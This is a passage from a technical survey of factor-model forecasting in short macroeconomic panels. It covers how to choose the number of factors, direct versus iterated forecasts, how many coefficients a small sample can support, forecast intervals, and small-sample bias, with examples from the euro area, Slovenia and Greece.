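Qiao and colleagues also tested the methods on 119 series from FRED-MD, starting in 1960. They forecast the last 50 months, up to September 2024, re-estimating the loadings each month. They forecast each factor from its own past and multiplied the result by the loadings to get a forecast of every series. The table shows the mean squared error over all 119 standardised series:

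| Months ahead | Factors | Principal components | Standard autocovariance | Weight-calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.303 | 1.177 | 1.167 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.318 | 1.325 | 1.204 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.297 | 1.342 | 1.206 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.172 | 1.139 | 1.132 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.184 | 1.236 | 1.148 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.179 | 1.247 | 1.152 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.186 | 1.143 | 1.140 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.192 | 1.138 | 1.130 |
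| 3 | 5 | 1.189 | 1.143 | 1.138 |

The weight-calibrated estimator had the lowest error in every row. Its error was 7% to 10% lower than that of principal components one month ahead and 2% to 5% lower at the longer horizons. However, the comparison has no autoregressive benchmark, and the forecasts leave out each series' idiosyncratic history, which a factor forecast would normally include through the target's lags. The comparison also used more than 700 months for estimation, so its results are a poor guide to a panel of 40 quarters.

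Having many more series than observations distorts the sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors. To address this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models*, put prior distributions directly on the directions and strengths of the factors. They report competitive forecasts at medium and long horizons, although their model treats observations from different periods as independent.

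### Rules for the number of factors

The oldest rule for choosing the number of factors is informal. The forecaster plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest (a scree plot) and keeps the factors that come before the curve flattens. Hindrayanto and colleagues found that the first component explained 20% to 30% of the variance in their European panels and that components after the fourth added little, so they considered at most four factors.

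Bai and Ng replaced this judgement with a formula. Let V(k) be the average squared residual when k factors are used. For standardised data this is 1 minus the share of variance that they explain. The forecaster chooses the k that minimises

IC_p2(k) = ln V(k) + k × [(N + T)/(NT)] × ln(min(N, T)).

V(k), the variance left unexplained by k factors, falls with every extra factor, and the second term penalizes each one added. With 120 series and 40 quarters, the penalty is 0.123 per factor, so a new factor must remove at least 11.6% of the remaining variance. That is about twice the share of variance that the first component would explain in a panel of pure noise this size.

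Two related criteria have smaller penalties. IC_p1 replaces the last logarithm with ln(NT/(N + T)), which lowers the hurdle to 10.7%. IC_p3 uses ln(min(N, T))/min(N, T) as the whole penalty per factor, which lowers the hurdle to 8.8%. All three criteria give the same number of factors in very large panels, but often not in small ones.

The penalty has to depend on both N and T because estimated factors fit some of the noise, which ordinary information criteria don't account for. In Bai and Ng's simulations with one true factor, 100 series and 40 periods, a version of the Akaike criterion with a penalty based only on T chose the maximum of eight factors every time.

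Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein's eigenvalue ratio (2013) has no penalty. It divides each eigenvalue by the next one and chooses the k with the largest ratio, which Barigozzi and Hallin describe as a variant of the scree plot. The table applies it and two of Bai and Ng's criteria to an invented panel of 120 series and 40 quarters, in which the sixth component explains 3% of the variance and later ones decline gradually:

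| k | Share explained by component k | V(k) | IC_p2 | IC_p3 | Eigenvalue ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 0.700 | −0.234 | −0.264 | **2.50** |
| 2 | 12% | 0.580 | −0.299 | −0.360 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.500 | **−0.324** | −0.416 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.450 | −0.307 | **−0.430** | 1.43 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.415 | −0.265 | −0.418 | 1.17 |

The eigenvalue ratio selects one factor, IC_p2 selects three, and IC_p3 selects four. The eigenvalue ratio tends to select too few factors when the first is much stronger than the rest, because it picks the number of factors after which the eigenvalues show the largest proportional drop.

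*Testing Hypotheses About the Number of Factors in Large Factor Models* (Onatski, 2009) develops a formal test of k factors against more than k, using the eigenvalues of the panel's comovement at a chosen frequency. The test compares each gap between successive eigenvalues with the next gap. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 4, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0. The ratio for testing one factor against two is (4 − 1.5)/(1.5 − 1.2) = 8.3, and for two against three it is (1.5 − 1.2)/(1.2 − 1.0) = 1.5. Noise eigenvalues tend to lie close together, so a large ratio suggests another factor. Onatski provides the critical values.

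This test counts underlying shocks, so it counts a factor that acts with a lag only once. *Eigenvalue Ratio Estimators for the Number of Dynamic Factors*, by Cavicchioli, Forni and colleagues, adapts Ahn and Horenstein's ratio to count these shocks. A forecaster using ordinary principal components may need more factors than either method indicates.

### How the rules err in short panels

Bai and Ng concluded that their criteria are precise when both N and T are at least 40, but the precision also depends on the noise. The table shows the average number of factors chosen, with a maximum of eight allowed, in 1,000 simulated panels with 100 series, 40 periods and five true factors.

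| Idiosyncratic components | IC_p1 | IC_p2 | IC_p3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, same variance as the common components | 4.88 | 4.68 | 4.99 |
| Independent, twice that variance | 2.79 | 1.91 | 4.47 |
| Correlated over time | 5.52 | 4.53 | 8.00 |
| Correlated across series | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.63 |
| Correlated over time and across series | 6.43 | 5.52 | 8.00 |

When the factors explain only a third of the variance, as in the second row, IC_p2 missed about three of the five factors. Persistent noise leads the criteria to choose too many factors, because slow movements in unrelated series look alike over 40 periods. With such noise, IC_p3 chose the maximum every time. Real macroeconomic series have both problems, so the errors may partly cancel, but a forecaster cannot know which one dominates.

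More observations help. In the second row, the average for IC_p2 rises from 1.91 to 2.61 when T increases from 40 to 60, and to 3.61 when T is 100. With only 10 periods, all of these criteria chose eight factors even when there was just one. Ten periods allow at most nine components, so eight of them leave almost no residual, and the logarithm of V(k) falls faster than the penalty rises. The maximum number of factors considered should therefore be well below T.

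Two refinements aim to make the criteria more reliable. *Determining the number of factors in a large-dimensional generalised factor model* (2022) proposes modified criteria that did better overall than the originals in simulations, though both versions were satisfactory once N and T exceeded 40. Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso (2007), in *A Robust Criterion for Determining the Number of Static Factors*, multiply Bai and Ng's penalty by a constant and try many values of that constant. The forecaster looks for a number of factors that stays the same over a range of constants and across subsamples, which are very short if the panel covers only 40 quarters.

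The eigenvalue ratio tends to choose too few factors when N is small. Qiao and colleagues simulated panels with three factors, 300 periods and noise correlated across series. With 50 series, the ratio found all three factors in 65% of the panels, and in only 10% when the factors were weaker. With 400 series, these figures rose to 100% and 85%. In *Consistent estimation of high-dimensional factor models when the factor number is over-estimated* (2018), Barigozzi and Cho also report that the ratio sometimes chooses too few factors. They report that Bai and Ng's criterion, by contrast, chose too many when the noise was moderately correlated across series, especially in small panels.

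For forecasting, the cost of these errors matters more than the count itself. Stock and Watson simulated panels of 50 series and compared the forecast from estimated factors with the one a forecaster would make if the true factors were known. A score of 1 in the table means that the two forecasts are identical:

| Periods | True factors | Maximum allowed | Correct number used | IC_p1 | IC_p2 | IC_p3 |
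| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

IC_p2 works well with two factors but loses much of the signal with five. IC_p3 does badly with two factors when up to ten are allowed. When Stock and Watson lowered the maximum to two, IC_p3's score with 25 periods rose from 0.28 to 0.90. A low maximum is therefore a simple safeguard in a short panel. IC_p1 was a reasonable compromise in these simulations.

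*Selection of the number of factors in presence of structural instability* finds that the estimated number of factors in standard macroeconomic and financial panels varies substantially between methods and over 30 years. Its simulations suggest that changing loadings are one reason. When a forecaster re-estimates the number at every date, a change in the estimate may therefore reflect unstable loadings rather than a new factor.

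### The number that forecasts best

All these rules estimate how many factors describe the panel. Bai and Ng acknowledge that a different number may be best for forecasting a particular target. A factor that moves many interest rates and exchange rates can be important in the panel but useless for predicting employment. The target may instead depend on a minor factor, as in Boivin and Ng's simulations, where the useful factor appeared only in the second component.

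Each additional factor also adds a coefficient to the forecasting equation. If the factors are treated as known, the earlier formula for expected squared error implies that moving from two factors to eight with 40 usable observations improves the forecast only if it reduces the unexplained variance of the target by more than 16%. With 400 observations, a reduction of 1.5% is enough. The eight factors that McCracken and Ng found in FRED-MD may describe the American economy well but still be far too many for a forecasting regression with few observations.

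Stock and Watson's forecasts of American industrial production 12 months ahead show how quickly the gains can run out. Using 149 series and forecasting the years 1970 to 1997, they obtained these relative MSEs:

| Factors | Relative MSE |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| Chosen by IC_p3 | 0.58 |

One factor was barely better than an autoregression, and nearly all the improvement came from adding the second and third. Choosing the number with IC_p3 worked almost as well as using the best fixed number, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. But the panel was long and the result covers a single target, so three may not be the right number for inflation or for another country.

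The forecaster can instead choose factors by how well they predict the target, for example with BIC in the forecasting equation. Hindrayanto and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging over models with one to four factors, citing earlier evidence that such averages forecast better than models selected by information criteria. Averaging is attractive when the criteria disagree as much as they do in short panels, but the forecaster must still set a sensible maximum number of factors, and the average gives weight to models that may have too few. In Stock and Watson's example, the one-factor model would have been a poor one to include.

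## Estimating the forecasting equation with few observations

Once the forecaster has the factors, they run an ordinary regression of the target on them. In a short panel this regression is usually the weak point, because having many series does little to help estimate its coefficients.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

There are two ways to forecast more than one period ahead. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon h, with the target h periods later as the dependent variable. An iterated forecast applies a one-period model h times, feeding each forecast into the next.

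Suppose that quarterly output growth follows y(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.3 y(t) + 0.4 F(t), and the factor follows F(t+1) = 0.7 F(t). Growth is now 1.0% and the factor is −1. The iterated forecast for next quarter is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.4%. The factor should then be −0.7, so the forecast for the quarter after is 0.5 + 0.12 − 0.28 = 0.34%. Substituting the equations into each other gives y(t+2) = 0.65 + 0.09 y(t) + 0.40 F(t), which also gives 0.34%. A direct forecast estimates the three coefficients in this combined equation from observations two quarters apart and needs no model of the factor.

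Iterated and direct forecasts agree when the one-period model and its coefficients are exactly right. In practice, iterating gives more precise estimates if the model is right, but it repeats the model's errors at every step. If the factor depended on its last two values and the model included only one, the iterated forecast would carry that error forward. The direct regression would still find the best coefficients for its own horizon, but it has fewer pairs of predictors and outcomes to estimate them from.

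Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared the two for autoregressions on 170 monthly American series from 1959 to 2002. The table shows the average MSE of direct forecasts divided by that of iterated ones, so values above 1 favour iterating:

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
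| Prices, wages and money (35) | BIC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | BIC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts were clearly more accurate than iterated ones only for prices, wages and money, and only when the iterated model had few lags. These series depend on a long stretch of their own past, so a one-period model with few lags is misspecified, and iterating it compounds the error. The advantage disappeared when the iterated model had 12 lags. Most of these models were estimated on at least 20 years of data. A smaller sample should favour iterating even more strongly, because precision then matters more.

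Choosing between direct and iterated forecasts is harder with factor models, because iterating requires a forecast of the factors too. Stock and Watson chose direct forecasts because they feared that estimating the many coefficients of a vector autoregression for the factors would make the forecasts worse. Boivin and Ng (2005) compared five methods in *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts*. No method was clearly best when the data were simple and the forecaster knew how they evolved. With more realistic data, forecasting the target directly, without specifying the dynamics of the factors, gave the smallest errors.

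Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, simplified iterated forecasting by predicting the factors only from their own past, leaving out the target. The factors were one principal component from each of five groups of series. On the same 170 series, their factor-augmented models generally beat models based on a series' own past, except for prices and wages. An earlier version, *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, concluded from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, when estimation error matters most, and that direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

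A panel of 40 quarters has both problems. With one or two factors, iterating adds few coefficients and is worth trying alongside the direct forecast. With four or five, the direct equation is probably safer. One period ahead, the two methods use the same regression, so the choice doesn't matter.

### Three versions of the equation

Stock and Watson estimated their direct equation in three versions, and most later studies have used the same ones:

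| Version | Range searched | Models compared | Most coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current factors only | 1 to 12 factors | 12 | 13 |
| Current factors and own lags | 1 to 12 factors, 0 to 6 own lags | 84 | 19 |
| Current and lagged factors, and own lags | 1 to 4 factors, each for 1 to 3 periods, 0 to 6 own lags | 84 | 19 |

The second version includes the target's own lags, which often contain information that the factors don't. For example, a strike or a tax change can shift the target for several quarters without affecting the rest of the panel, and only the target's own lags will reflect this. The first version is enough if the lags add no information to the factors.

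The third version allows for delays, as when orders rise two quarters before output does. It can require many coefficients, because every factor must have the same number of lags. With four factors, each additional lag adds four coefficients.

These ranges suit a sample of several hundred months. In a panel of 40 quarters, an equation with 19 coefficients would have about one coefficient for every two observations. All three versions also require at least one factor. With little data, it makes sense to also consider a model with no factors, so that the forecaster can fall back on the autoregression.

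### Choosing lags with BIC

For an equation with d coefficients and n usable pairs of observations, the Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = ln(SSR/n) + d × ln(n)/n,

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals. The forecaster picks the candidate with the lowest value. Each extra coefficient adds a penalty of ln(n)/n.

BIC chooses very small models in short samples. With 40 quarters and a four-quarter horizon, n is 36, and an extra coefficient lowers BIC only if it cuts the residual variance by at least 9.5%. An extra lag of each of four factors has to cut it by at least 33%. With 400 observations, one extra coefficient has to cut it by only 1.5%.

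The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces ln(n) with 2, which lowers the required improvement in fit at n = 36 to 5.4%. This is close to the point where adding a single coefficient starts to improve the forecast. A useless predictor improves the fit by about 1/n on average and worsens the forecast by about the same amount, so a useful one has to improve the fit by roughly 2/n. BIC will reject some predictors that would have helped, but it gives more protection when the forecaster compares 84 models, since a few of them will fit well by luck.

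Forecasts of growth over several periods create another problem because their errors overlap. Growth over the year to March and growth over the year to June have three quarters in common, so one surprise affects four successive errors. Thirty-six overlapping observations contain only about nine separate years. Pesaran and colleagues showed that this overlap makes the usual penalty for extra coefficients, which counts each coefficient as one, wrong in small samples. When shocks are unpredictable from quarter to quarter, their corrected formula counts the coefficient on a predictor with no persistence as one, but the coefficient on a predictor with an autocorrelation of 0.8 as about three. Factors are often that persistent. In their tests on American data, this kind of correction to AIC usually improved direct forecasts.

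### What each coefficient costs

Suppose the forecaster has T usable observations, k coefficients including the constant, and errors with constant variance σ² that are uncorrelated over time. Estimation error then adds some variance to the forecast, and the amount depends on how unusual the current values of the predictors are. Averaged over the values in the sample, it is exactly σ² × k/T. If the future resembles the past, the forecast error variance is therefore about

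σ² × (1 + k/T).

Six coefficients and 40 observations raise it by 15%. Two coefficients, as in an autoregression with one lag, raise it by 5%.

Now suppose that the factors would reduce the error variance by a share g if the forecaster knew all the coefficients. The factor forecast has an expected squared error of (1 − g)σ²(1 + k_factor/T), and the autoregression has σ²(1 + k_AR/T). Setting the first below the second and solving for T gives the break-even sample:

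T > ((1 − g) × k_factor − k_AR) / g.

With g = 0.10, six coefficients in the factor equation and two in the autoregression, this is (5.4 − 2)/0.10 = 34 observations. With ten coefficients in the factor equation, it is (9 − 2)/0.10 = 70. The table gives other cases, all with two coefficients in the autoregression. The figures in brackets use the earlier exact formula, which has k/(T − k − 1) in place of k/T.

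| Reduction in error variance (g) | 4 coefficients | 6 coefficients | 10 coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 36 (43) | 74 (83) | 150 (163) |
| 10% | 16 (23) | 34 (43) | 70 (83) |
| 20% | 6 (13) | 14 (23) | 30 (43) |

A 10% reduction in error variance lowers RMSE by only 5%, so these assumptions about the value of the factors are modest. Even so, a model with ten coefficients needs 70 or 80 quarters of data, which is more than many countries have. About 20 quarters are enough for a model with four coefficients.

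The formula is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that the forecaster fixed the equation in advance, when searching for lags and factors usually adds error. It treats the factors as observed and the coefficients as stable. It also ignores overlapping errors. If the overlap made each coefficient count as three in a year-ahead forecast, the break-even sample would rise from 34 quarters to about 100, although the factors may also be more useful at that horizon. Stock and Watson found that the relative performance of factor forecasts improved as the horizon lengthened.

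### Forecast intervals

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, worked out how much uncertainty the estimated factors add. Their forecast error variance has three parts:

σ² + (1/T) × z′ V(coefficients) z + (1/N) × γ′ V(factors) γ.

Here z is the list of current predictor values, including the constant, and γ holds the coefficients on the factors. The two V terms are matrices that measure the sampling variance of the estimated coefficients and of the latest factor values, scaled so that they converge as T and N grow. The 1/T term comes from estimating the coefficients, and averaging it over the sample gives the k/T rule. The 1/N term comes from estimating the latest factor values.

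With many series, the 1/N term is usually small. For example, if a single factor has a variance of 1 and loadings of 1 on 100 series, and the idiosyncratic components are independent with variance 1, the noise in the estimated factor has a variance of 0.01. If the factor reduces the target's error variance by 10%, this noise adds only about 0.1% to the forecast error variance. Correlations of 0.1 between the idiosyncratic components would raise that to about 1.2%. By comparison, estimating six coefficients from 40 observations adds 15%. In a short panel that already has many series, simplifying the forecasting equation therefore helps far more than adding another 100 series.

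Bai and Ng also proved that if N is large relative to the square root of T, the estimated coefficients have the same large-sample distribution as if the forecaster had observed the factors. This condition seems to hold with 120 series and 40 observations, since the square root of 40 is about 6.3, but estimated factors can still bias the coefficients in small samples.

If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the target is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the total variance. Suppose the forecast for quarterly growth is 0.6%, and σ is 0.5 percentage points. The equation has a constant and three other coefficients, estimated from 40 observations. At typical predictor values, the 1/T term is 0.25 × 4/40 = 0.025. If the factor has a coefficient of 0.3 and its noise has a variance of 0.02, the 1/N term is 0.0018. Adding these terms to σ² = 0.25 gives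 a total variance of 0.277, so the interval runs from −0.43% to 1.63%. Using σ alone would give −0.38% to 1.58%.

The difference is larger in unusual times. If the three predictors were uncorrelated and each lay three standard deviations from its mean, as in a severe recession, the 1/T term would be 0.25 × (1 + 27)/40 = 0.175. The interval would then be about 30% wider than one based on σ alone.

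In simulations with 50 observations, two factors and a four-period horizon, the 95% intervals contained the actual outcome 93% to 94% of the time. Intervals for the expected value of the target, which leave out σ², were less reliable. Their coverage was 91% to 95% when the idiosyncratic components were independent, but 80% to 87% when the components were correlated and the formula did not account for this. A version that allows for the correlation raised coverage to between 85% and 91%. These equations had three coefficients, and Bai and Ng assumed that the forecaster knew the number of factors, so the results are weak evidence of how the intervals would perform for a model chosen from 84 candidates with 30 observations.

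Two adjustments are sensible in short samples. The formula estimates σ² by dividing the sum of squared residuals by T. With 40 observations, this understates σ² by about 10% if there are four coefficients and by 25% if there are ten. Dividing by T − k, where k is the number of coefficients, corrects this. The normality assumption is also doubtful for data that include crises. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models* replaces it with repeated resampling, and finds that this gives more accurate intervals when the number of series is fairly small, even if the errors are normal.

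### Simulated short panels

The most detailed study of factor forecasts in samples this short is *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables Using Diffusion Indexes in Short Samples with Structural Change*, by Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten (working paper 2006, published 2008). They simulated panels with 30 periods and 50 series, 50 periods and 50 or 100 series, and 150 periods and 50 series. They generated each panel from one to five factors, and the target was the sum of the previous period's factors plus noise. They forecast only one period ahead and used an autoregression with one lag as the benchmark.

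One study compared four forecasts that differed in what had to be estimated. The first used the true factors and coefficients. The second used the true factors but estimated the coefficients. The third estimated both but used the true number of factors. The fourth estimated both and used BIC to choose the factors, up to three lags of each, and the target's own lags.

With 30 periods, estimation error already made forecasts less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grew with the number of factors. Adding factors improved forecasts made with the true factors and coefficients, since more of the target became predictable, but markedly worsened forecasts made with estimated ones. The factor forecasts that relied on BIC did badly when there were four or five factors, because BIC tended to choose too few factors or to keep only one lag of the target. The autoregression forecast about as well with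 BIC as with one fixed lag.

Increasing the sample from 30 to 50 periods helped considerably. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to better estimates of the forecasting equation's coefficients, since 30 periods were already enough to estimate the factors fairly accurately. Using 100 series or 150 periods brought further gains.

The autoregression did well because the target's past values contain information about the persistent factors that drive it. If all the factors are equally persistent, the target follows a simple pattern that one or two lags approximate closely. The factors still contain more information than the lags, but with few observations, the added error from estimating more coefficients and choosing among models can outweigh that advantage.

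These simulations favor factor models by making the factors strong predictors. Each factor and the noise have a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, so the factors account for half of the target's variance when there is one factor and five sixths when there are five. With known coefficients, they would reduce the error variance by 43% to 82% compared with the autoregression. By the break-even formula, factor models should easily beat the autoregression at those values, even with 30 observations. The BIC version still did poorly, which suggests that choosing the model can add more forecast error than estimating it. Factors half as useful would be realistic for many targets, and when Banerjee and colleagues reduced the variance of the factors, the autoregression often beat the BIC version. Doubling the variance made the factor forecasts strongly dominant even with 30 periods.

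They also let the economy change during the sample, in three ways:

- **Loadings that drift** did the most damage. With 30 periods and four or five factors, the BIC version could do worse than the autoregression.
- **A sudden break in the persistence of the factors**, halfway through the sample, helped or hurt depending on its direction and the size of the panel.
- **Gradual changes in persistence** made little difference.

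Drifting loadings seemed to matter much less with 50 or more periods, partly because the design made the loadings move by smaller steps in longer samples. By the end of a 30-period panel, a loading had typically drifted by about 0.9, compared with 0.4 in a panel of 150. In real data, a longer sample usually gives loadings more time to change.

Correlation among the idiosyncratic components hardly affected the results. The study did not simulate changes in the coefficients of the forecasting equation, which are an important cause of forecast failure in practice. Factor forecasts beat the autoregression in most of the simulated cases. The exceptions were mainly very short samples with many relevant factors.

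### The euro area

Banerjee and colleagues forecast three euro-area variables one month ahead, using 58 monthly series from February 1991 to October 2005. They estimated the first model on 59 months of data and added one month at a time. They also ran separate tests for the years before and after the euro's introduction in 1999. Each test started with 58 or 59 months of data and covered 24 months of forecasts.

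The table gives MSE relative to an autoregression with lags chosen by BIC. "BIC version" is the equation with own lags and factor lags. "Pre-selected" means that the factors are estimated only from series sufficiently correlated with the target, around 20 of the 58. The last two columns use all 58 series.

| Target and forecast period | BIC version | BIC version, pre-selected | Average of factor forecasts | Best single version |
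| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation, 1997–2005 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Inflation, 1997–98 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Inflation, late 2003–2005 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Manufacturing, 1997–2005 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Manufacturing, 1997–98 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Manufacturing, late 2003–2005 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment, 1997–2005 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
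| Unemployment, 1997–98 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment, late 2003–2005 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The gains for manufacturing growth were moderate but fairly consistent. For unemployment, the factors made forecasts worse over the full period, whichever version the forecaster used. The unemployment rate changes slowly from month to month, so forecasts based on its own past are probably hard to improve on at this horizon.

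For inflation, the factors reduced the MSE by more than a third in 1997–98 but did not reduce it after 2003. Both tests started with almost the same number of months, so sample length cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to unstable loadings. The coefficient on the second factor rose around the introduction of the euro in all three equations, and that factor's share of the panel's variance changed at the same time, while the persistence of the first two factors stayed roughly constant. This matches the kind of instability that did the most damage in the simulations. Still, 24 forecasts are few, and the two MSE ratios, 0.63 and 1.01, both have standard errors close to 0.18.

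Pre-selection improved the BIC version's forecasts of manufacturing growth in every period, and of inflation in all but the first. The original factors explained manufacturing growth poorly, so there was more room for improvement. But the correlation threshold was 0.25 for inflation and 0.15 for the other two targets, and a forecaster at the time would have had to choose these thresholds without seeing the results.

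### Slovenia

Slovenia was a harder test because the panel had 95 quarterly series but covered only 48 quarters, from 1994 to 2005, during which the country finished its move to a market economy and joined the European Union. Banerjee and colleagues forecast each of the last 18 quarters one quarter ahead, so they had at most 30 quarters of data for the first forecast.

| Target | BIC version | BIC version, pre-selected | Average of factor forecasts | Best single version | Autoregression in second differences |
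| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Core inflation | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The headline result is a 68% reduction in MSE for core inflation, but most of it did not come from the panel. The best model had four factors and an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the new forecast and is one of several remedies for breaks. Core inflation was falling as Slovenia prepared to adopt the euro, so forecasts based on its past average were persistently too high. An autoregression with the same correction, or one in second differences, reduced the MSE by 55% without any factors. Without the correction, the best factor model had a relative MSE of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the corrected autoregression. If that autoregression is the benchmark, the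 relative MSE of the best factor model with the correction is 0.32/0.45 = 0.71.

For GDP growth, the BIC version has a relative MSE of exactly 1.00 with a standard error of zero, presumably because BIC rejected all the factors and left only the autoregression. This is expected with about 30 observations, since BIC penalizes added variables heavily, and the forecasts were at least no less accurate than the autoregression's.

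Pre-selection left 20 to 30 of the 95 series and improved the BIC version for all three targets. The best models with pre-selection reduced the MSE by 14% for GDP growth, 37% for consumer price inflation and 74% for core inflation. The gains are larger than in the euro area, perhaps because many of the 95 series for this small economy are only weakly related to any particular target.

Each of the best results was selected from many versions. The published comparison lists 20 individual factor versions for the euro area and 35 for Slovenia before pre-selection, and with only 18 forecasts, the best of 35 will often beat the benchmark by luck. The BIC version and the average are closer to what a forecaster could have chosen beforehand. Without pre-selection, at least one of these two failed to beat the autoregression for four of the six targets over the full forecast periods. The average is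 also an imperfect guide, since for Slovenian GDP it did worse than every uncorrected version listed, so it must have included other models.

### Other short panels

In an earlier study of ten new EU members, with 34 quarters of data, the same researchers found that factor models often forecast better than simple time-series models. They also cite useful applications of factor models with fewer than 50 observations for New Zealand and the euro area.

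The coefficients add up quickly, as a later example shows. Kazanas, in *Short term forecasting of Greek GDP growth using Dynamic Factor Models*, used 95 series for Greece covering the 70 quarters from the start of 2000 to the middle of 2017. He divided them into real, financial and survey series and took one factor from each group. He used BIC (the Schwarz criterion) to select an equation with one lag of GDP growth and the current value and two lags of each factor. This equation has 11 coefficients, including the constant. To forecast the next quarter, he first forecast the three factors with a vector autoregression, which has another 18 coefficients.

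With 11 coefficients and about 67 usable quarters, the break-even formula implies that the factors must reduce the error variance by at least 11.5% to match an autoregression with two coefficients. Much of this required reduction looks avoidable, because the six coefficients on the financial and survey factors all had t-statistics of 1.1 or less in absolute value. Dropping them would leave five coefficients and lower the required reduction to about 4.2%.

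The real factor had a t-statistic of 7.6, but it was estimated from a group of series that included GDP and its main components. Some of the close fit therefore comes from relating GDP to itself in the same quarter, which does not help to forecast the next one. Kazanas describes the out-of-sample forecasts as satisfactory but reports no comparison with an autoregression, so his results don't show whether using the panel improved the forecasts.

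In *High dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, Pesaran and Smith (2024) combined individually selected predictors with estimated factors to forecast British inflation from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023, a period that included the pandemic and the surge in energy prices. Parsimonious models performed well.

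## How short samples bias the factors and the coefficients

The k/T rule describes random error, which may make a coefficient estimated from 40 quarters too high or too low. Other errors, called bias, go in the same direction in most samples. For example, noise in the estimated factors pulls their coefficients towards zero, and an autoregression usually underestimates the target's persistence. Panels with few series have different biases from panels with few periods, and a correction designed for one kind does little to reduce the other.

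### Few series and noisy factors

Suppose that one factor with a variance of 1 drives N series, all with the same loading λ, and that the idiosyncratic components are independent with variance v. A forecaster who averages the series and divides by λ gets the factor plus some noise. The variance of the noise is

s² = v / (N × λ²).

In a regression of the target on this estimate, only the true factor helps to explain the target, but the noise adds to the variance of the predictor. The estimated coefficient therefore approaches γ/(1 + s²) instead of the true γ, however many periods the sample has. This is called errors-in-variables bias. With a squared loading of 0.2 and v = 0.8, so that the factor explains a fifth of the variance of each series, the coefficient shrinks as follows:

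| Series (N) | Noise variance (s²) | Estimated coefficient as a share of γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 120 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The principal components algorithm rescales each estimated factor to a variance of 1, so the coefficient appears to shrink less. It becomes γ/√(1 + s²), which with 20 series is 0.91 of γ instead of 0.83. The rescaling doesn't change the forecast, because it makes the factor smaller by the same proportion as it makes the coefficient larger.

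Noise in the estimated factor also biases the coefficients on other predictors that are correlated with the factor, including the target's own lags. Suppose the factor and one lag each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. With 20 series, the factor's coefficient (before rescaling) falls to 0.76 of its true value. The lag's coefficient rises by 0.14 times the factor's true coefficient, because the lag partly captures the variation in the factor that the noise obscures.

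Gonçalves and Perron (2011), in *Bootstrapping factor-augmented regression models*, derived the bias for any number of factors and other predictors. The bias is proportional to the coefficients on the factors, so it is zero if the factors don't help predict the target. It also depends on how strongly the idiosyncratic components are correlated across series.

The effect of the bias on inference depends on its size relative to the standard error. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard error in proportion to 1/√T, so their ratio is proportional to √T/N. For example, with 20 series, a true coefficient of 0.5 on a factor with a variance of 1, and a regression error with a variance of 1, the bias is about −0.04 regardless of the number of periods. With 40 quarters, the standard error is 0.16, about four times the bias, so the bias hardly affects a test. With 600 months, the standard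 error is 0.04, so the confidence interval is off-centre by about one standard error.

This bias can therefore be worse in a long, narrow panel than in a short, wide one. With 120 series, √T/N is 0.05 for 40 quarters and 0.20 for 600 months. *Bootstrapping Factor Models With Cross Sectional Dependence* (Gonçalves and Perron, 2018) lists several financial studies with much higher ratios: 0.76 for a study of commodity prices, 1.26 and 1.54 for two models of bond yields, and 1.93 for a study of stock returns.

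### Few periods

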